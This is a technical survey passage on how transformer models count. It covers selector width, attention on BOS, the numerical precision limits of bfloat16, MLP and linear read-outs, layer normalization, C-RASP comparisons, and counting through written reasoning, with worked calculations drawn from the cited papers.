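Several studies from 2026 find counts inside models but don't find selector width. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads that track how close a sentence is to a requested length. They read from the token that gives the unit of length, and each is most active over a different part of the sentence. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target. The heads divide the work much as Haiku's do, but the signal from the fixed token gets stronger as the count rises, whereas with selector width it would get weaker.

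*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The count was readable in the residual stream at all four depths tested. This shows that the models represent the count, but it doesn't show which attention pattern produces it. Interventions showed that the models didn't use the direction the researchers had read the count from at the position where they give their answer. A readable count may therefore differ from the signal a model uses.

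The closest match to the mathematics of selector width comes from models that count objects in images. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) considers a head that reads M image tokens, of which n show objects and the rest show background. If each object token gets r times the weight of a background token, the objects' total share of attention is

A(n) = nr / (M + n(r − 1))

Here the background plays a similar role to BOS, because the share of attention left on it indicates how many objects there are. For M = 100 and r = 10, going from one object to two raises the objects' share by about 0.078, while going from ten to eleven raises it by 0.026. The paper uses this to help explain why the internal representations of larger counts overlap in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. But the formula describes an idealized head, and the overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses this share to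 count.

Models that reason in text before answering can count another way. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on weighing up letters scattered through the input, with and without reasoning first. When the models answered directly, they attended most to the latest letter, and their answers didn't reliably reflect the total. When they reasoned first, they went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, which they attended to when giving the final answer. The model can then read a number from its own text instead of recovering one from how its attention is divided.

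## How far the method can count, and at what cost

In exact arithmetic, selector width has no upper limit, because the attention weight on BOS, 1/(1+w), is different for every count w. A real network has limited numerical precision and a limited number of parameters, and the BOS weight gets harder to decode as the count rises.

### The gap between neighboring counts

When the count rises from w to w + 1, the BOS weight falls by

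1/(w+1) − 1/(w+2) = 1/((w+1)(w+2))

The BOS weight differs by 1/110 between counts of 9 and 10, and by 1/10,100 between counts of 99 and 100. The MLP must turn each of these gaps into a difference of 1, so its slope must reach about 10,000 near a count of 100. An error of 0.00005 in the BOS weight there shifts the result by half a count.

If the BOS token sent 1,000 instead of 1, the MLP would need a slope 1,000 times smaller. Rounding would still be a problem, because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant bits, so larger numbers have larger rounding errors. Whether the gap is lost to rounding depends on its size relative to the weight, and that ratio is 1/(w+2) whatever value the token sends.

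In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, neighboring numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. Neighboring counts must therefore start to share a value somewhere between 128 and 256. In this range, the BOS weight rounds to a multiple of 1/32,768:

| Count w | BOS weight | Multiple of 1/32,768 | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 1/189 | 173.38 | 173 |
| 189 | 1/190 | 172.46 | 172 |
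| 190 | 1/191 | 171.56 | 172 |
| 191 | 1/192 | 170.67 | 171 |

Counts 189 and 190 are the first neighbors to round to the same weight, so no decoder can tell them apart. The next pair is 197 and 198. With the 24 significant bits of standard 32-bit numbers, neighboring counts stay distinct until almost 12 million. Both limits assume that the head computes the weight exactly and rounds it once, so errors within the softmax could lower them.

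### Decoding the count with an MLP

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examines how large a transformer has to be to report how often the last token occurs in its input. One of its constructions, CountAttend, is close to selector width. The last token attends to every copy of itself, and a position marker makes only the last position send a 1. If the token occurs w times, the head outputs 1/w and the MLP inverts it. This works without a BOS token because only the last position has to compute a count, and it always selects itself.

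The head must also keep unselected tokens from adding up to a noticeable share of the attention, so the gap between matching and non-matching scores must grow with the logarithm of the input length. Tracr's gap of 100 is more than enough, since it would take about 10⁴³ unselected tokens to shift the count by 0.5.

The MLP needs more resources. Yehudai and colleagues build it from four hidden units per possible count, so its width grows in proportion to the maximum length L. They also state that no ReLU network with one hidden layer can improve on this rate, but their proof relies on the assumption that a straight segment can't fit four consecutive counts to within 1/2, which is false for larger counts. For example, if x = 1/w for a count of w, the line 199.6 − 9,919x rounds to the correct count for every w from 91 to 109. Near a count of w, one segment can cover about 2√w counts, so the width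 only has to grow roughly as √L. About 100 segments would be enough to count to 10,000. However, the slope still has to reach about L².

### When the vocabulary is larger than the embedding

Yehudai and colleagues' other construction avoids the reciprocal by giving each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, much like the inventory that Behrens and colleagues describe. A head that attends equally to every position outputs each token's share of the input, and the MLP picks out the last token's share. As with the inventory, the model can turn this share into a count only if the input's length is fixed or known.

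This construction needs an embedding dimension d at least as large as the vocabulary size m. With fewer dimensions, the token vectors overlap and other tokens distort the count. CountAttend needs only slightly more than log m dimensions, because a token's vector just has to match itself better than the others.

Yehudai and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error for transformers of any depth:

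error ≥ L/2 − K·R/(m^(1/d) − 1)

R is the maximum norm of an embedding vector, and K limits how much the value matrices and MLPs can amplify a difference between inputs. If many tokens share a few dimensions, two of them must have similar embeddings. Suppose the input is L copies of one of these two tokens, followed by a final token. The correct count for the final token is L + 1 if it is the same as the copies and 1 if it is the other token in the pair. A network with a small K can't turn the slight difference between the embeddings into a difference of L between the counts, so at least one count will be badly wrong.

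If the vocabulary grows while d stays fixed, the guaranteed error approaches L/2. The bound is much weaker for a large language model. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the second term is about 355 × K × R, and K can grow exponentially with depth. The proof leaves out BOS tokens, and the theorem doesn't limit the query and key weights. If there is a BOS token, those weights could amplify a small difference between tokens into a large change in the attention weight on BOS, so the theorem doesn't directly limit selector width.

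In experiments by Yehudai and colleagues, small transformers trained from scratch made larger errors as the vocabulary grew, and a larger embedding delayed this loss of accuracy. Models trained on inputs of length 50 failed on longer ones. Four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, when required to answer immediately, also got worse as lists grew from 5 to 30 items. Crowded embeddings can't explain that result, because the lists contained at most eight different numbers. The researchers leave models with over 100 billion parameters to future work.

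### Reading the count without an MLP

A head can also make the count easier to decode by giving the fixed token much more weight. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model with one softmax head and no MLP. Its input is a string of up to L spaces and letters, followed by a boundary token. The boundary token plays the role of BOS, and the model outputs the number of spaces, w, at that position. A linear read-out turns the head's output into a single number, which the model rounds to the nearest integer.

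A linear read-out can't compute a reciprocal, so the head has to produce something almost proportional to the count. It can do this if the boundary token gets γ times as much weight as one space. In an input of w spaces and no letters, the spaces' share of the attention is w/(w+γ), and the read-out multiplies it by γ:

| γ | Prediction for w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
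| 100 | 0.990 | 9.091 | 50.000 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 9.995 | 99.502 |

With γ = 20,000, the prediction for 100 spaces is 20,000 × 100/20,100, or about 99.502, which rounds to 100. For 101 spaces it is about 100.493, which also rounds to 100, so the method can't count past 100 with this γ. In general, γ = 2L² is enough to count to L, and Shaffy and colleagues prove that γ must be at least about L²/4.

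In Tracr, γ is 1 and the MLP does the inversion. A large γ removes the need for an MLP, but the read-out still has to multiply by 20,000, compared with a slope of about 10,000 for selector width near the same count. The result is also sensitive to rounding. Storing the spaces' share in bfloat16 lowers the prediction for 100 spaces from 99.502 to 99.487, which rounds to 99 instead of 100.

Shaffy and colleagues measure how large the model's trained vectors must be for it to answer correctly up to L. Their measure is the smallest limit on every vector's norm, or length, that still allows correct answers. For the model above, this limit grows in proportion to L. The factor γ grows as L², but it is the product of two vectors, the embedding of a space and the read-out, so each needs a norm of order L. For γ = 20,000, each has a norm of about 141.

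Softmax causes this growth. If the head used its raw scores as attention weights, each space would add the same amount to the output, and the same model parameters would count exactly at any length.

### Layer normalization can help or hurt

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and rescales the result to a standard length. This discards the vector's original length, which could prevent counting. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reports that a standard one-layer encoder failed to learn to count. According to Shaffy and colleagues, that study identified layer normalization and softmax averaging as the obstacles, and a small encoder without either counted correctly on larger inputs than it had seen in training.

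Shaffy and colleagues find that the effect depends on where the normalization is and whether the model can adjust it. If it comes after attention, the count survives as an angle. Before normalization, the vector is a fixed part from the boundary token plus an equal step for each space. Normalization changes its length but not its direction, and the direction turns as spaces are added. If the steps are perpendicular to the fixed part and ω times as long, a linear read-out can produce

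w / √(1 + ω²w²)

With ω = 0.001 and w = 100, this is 99.504, almost the same as before, but the read-out now amplifies by a factor of 1,000 instead of 20,000. The smaller factor gives nearly the same result because ωw, which is 0.1 here, is squared and so adds only 0.01 under the root.

The required norm still grows as L^(3/2), faster than without normalization, because the normalized vector has a fixed length and the read-out must supply all the amplification. Many models also train a gain, which multiplies each coordinate separately after normalization. The gain and the read-out can then share the amplification, so the required norm grows only as L^(3/4).

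The table gives these rates for a fixed embedding dimension. The last two columns are for 16 dimensions and a norm limit of 100. The guaranteed length comes from a construction that may not be optimal, so a trained model can exceed it.

| Normalization | Required norm grows as | Guaranteed length | Longest length reached in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 169 | 100 |
| After attention, no gain | L^(3/2) | 54 | 100 |
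| After attention, learned gain | L^(3/4) | 928 | 2,000 |

Normalization before attention can put a hard limit on how far the model can count. It gives every embedding the same norm, which limits the attention scores and therefore γ. With 16 dimensions and no learned gain, Shaffy and colleagues' bound rules out correct counting on sequences longer than 110, however large the other weights are. A learned gain removes this limit, as do learned query and key matrices, which the basic model lacks.

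A classifier can avoid large norms by giving each possible count its own output vector and choosing the one with the highest score, because it only has to tell neighboring counts apart, not reproduce equal distances between them. However, it must store L + 1 output vectors, and the winning margins shrink as L grows. In one set of trained classifiers, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Tracr makes a similar tradeoff when it stores a count in one-hot form.

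These results describe what a transformer's weights can do, but training may not find such weights. Without normalization, only one of six models trained for L = 250 counted correctly on every possible input. None of the six trained for L = 500 did, even after 100 million updates. Their norms grew large enough early on, but γ lagged behind.

Shaffy and colleagues also looked at Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In its final layer, the representations of neighboring counts from 91 to 100 were less than half as far apart as those from 1 to 10. This resembles the crowding in the small model, but the cause is probably different, because all the test inputs had the same length, and the small model's formula gives equal spacing when length is fixed.

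### Comparing counts without decoding them

Many tasks don't require the count itself. To check whether a string has more opening than closing parentheses, a model only has to compare two counts. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, use such comparisons to avoid the reciprocal. They define C-RASP, a version of RASP with counting and comparison operations, and prove that its programs compile into softmax transformers with causal masking. Unlike Tracr's compilation, theirs doesn't require a maximum input length.

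At the i-th token after BOS, a head attends equally to BOS and the i tokens so far. If C₁ of these tokens are opening parentheses and C₂ are closing ones, the head can output C₁/(i+1) and C₂/(i+1). At the end of "(()", these are 2/4 and 1/4. Because the fractions have the same denominator, the larger one corresponds to the larger count.

The MLP also needs to give a clear yes or no, even when the fractions are very close. To do this, it uses the average of a value that is 1 at BOS and 0 at every other token. This average is 1/(i+1), the size of a difference of one count. To test whether C₁ ≤ C₂, the MLP computes (C₂ − C₁ + 0.5)/(i+1). Because counts are whole numbers, the result is at least 0.5/(i+1) if the answer is yes and at most −0.5/(i+1) if it is no. The MLP clips the result to these two values, and layer normalization rescales them to 1 and −1, which is useful because the answer depends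 only on the sign.

The comparison overwrites the counts, so the model keeps only the result of the comparison. It could recover a count by comparing it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, but that would take one comparison per possible value, much like Tracr's lookup table. C-RASP also can't count an arbitrary selector, though it can count matching tokens in a small alphabet by keeping a separate count for each letter.

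Such comparisons involve only sums and differences of counts. Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that softmax transformers can also test polynomial conditions, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's. The transformers can do this even without positional encodings or masking.

### Recovering position from BOS

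The value 1/(i+1) also identifies the current position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, use it to explain how a model with causal masking could determine word order without positional encodings. Their proof, which they credit to the ideas of Weiss and Lindner and their colleagues, uses the same calculation as RASP's `length` with causal masking. If BOS is position 1, the head outputs 1/t at position t, and the MLP recovers t.

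The proof assumes a wide enough MLP and has the same precision problem. In bfloat16, positions 190 and 191 would look identical. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters and no positional encodings, the models' attention patterns most resembled those of models that encode the distance between tokens, and least resembled those of models with absolute or rotary encodings.

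### Limited precision and written reasoning

Theoretical results about counting depend heavily on how many bits of precision they assume. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, distinguish fixed precision from precision that grows with the input. With fixed precision, a head can't attend equally to every token of an arbitrarily long input, because each token's share of attention eventually becomes too small to represent. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that this limit reduces transformers to a class of simple circuits, which can't determine whether a string has more a's than b's. Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length.

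Whether a counting method works also depends on how rounding is modeled. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that under one form of finite precision, softmax on long enough inputs gives equal weight to the highest-scoring tokens and none to the rest. This fits Tracr's head, where BOS and the selected tokens share the highest score. It would break Shaffy and colleagues' linear read-out on long enough inputs, because each space scores below the boundary token and would get no weight. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) finds that, under fixed precision, softmax and this kind of equal averaging are equally powerful in models that have no positional encodings and whose positions attend only to earlier tokens.

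Low precision is less of an obstacle if a model spreads a number over several coordinates. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs transformers that store positions in binary, so each coordinate only has to distinguish a few values. If these transformers can write out intermediate steps, they can carry out any computation that fits within a set number of steps, and their depth and width grow with the logarithm of that number. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

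The limits for one head or one layer don't carry over to models that reason in writing, because these models can keep a running total in their own text. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that this allows perfect counting under ideal assumptions. In practice, when Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, to count step by step, it sometimes added items that weren't in the list. It also wrote counting programs and made up their output, because it had no way to run them. A model with a code tool can run the program and use the real result.
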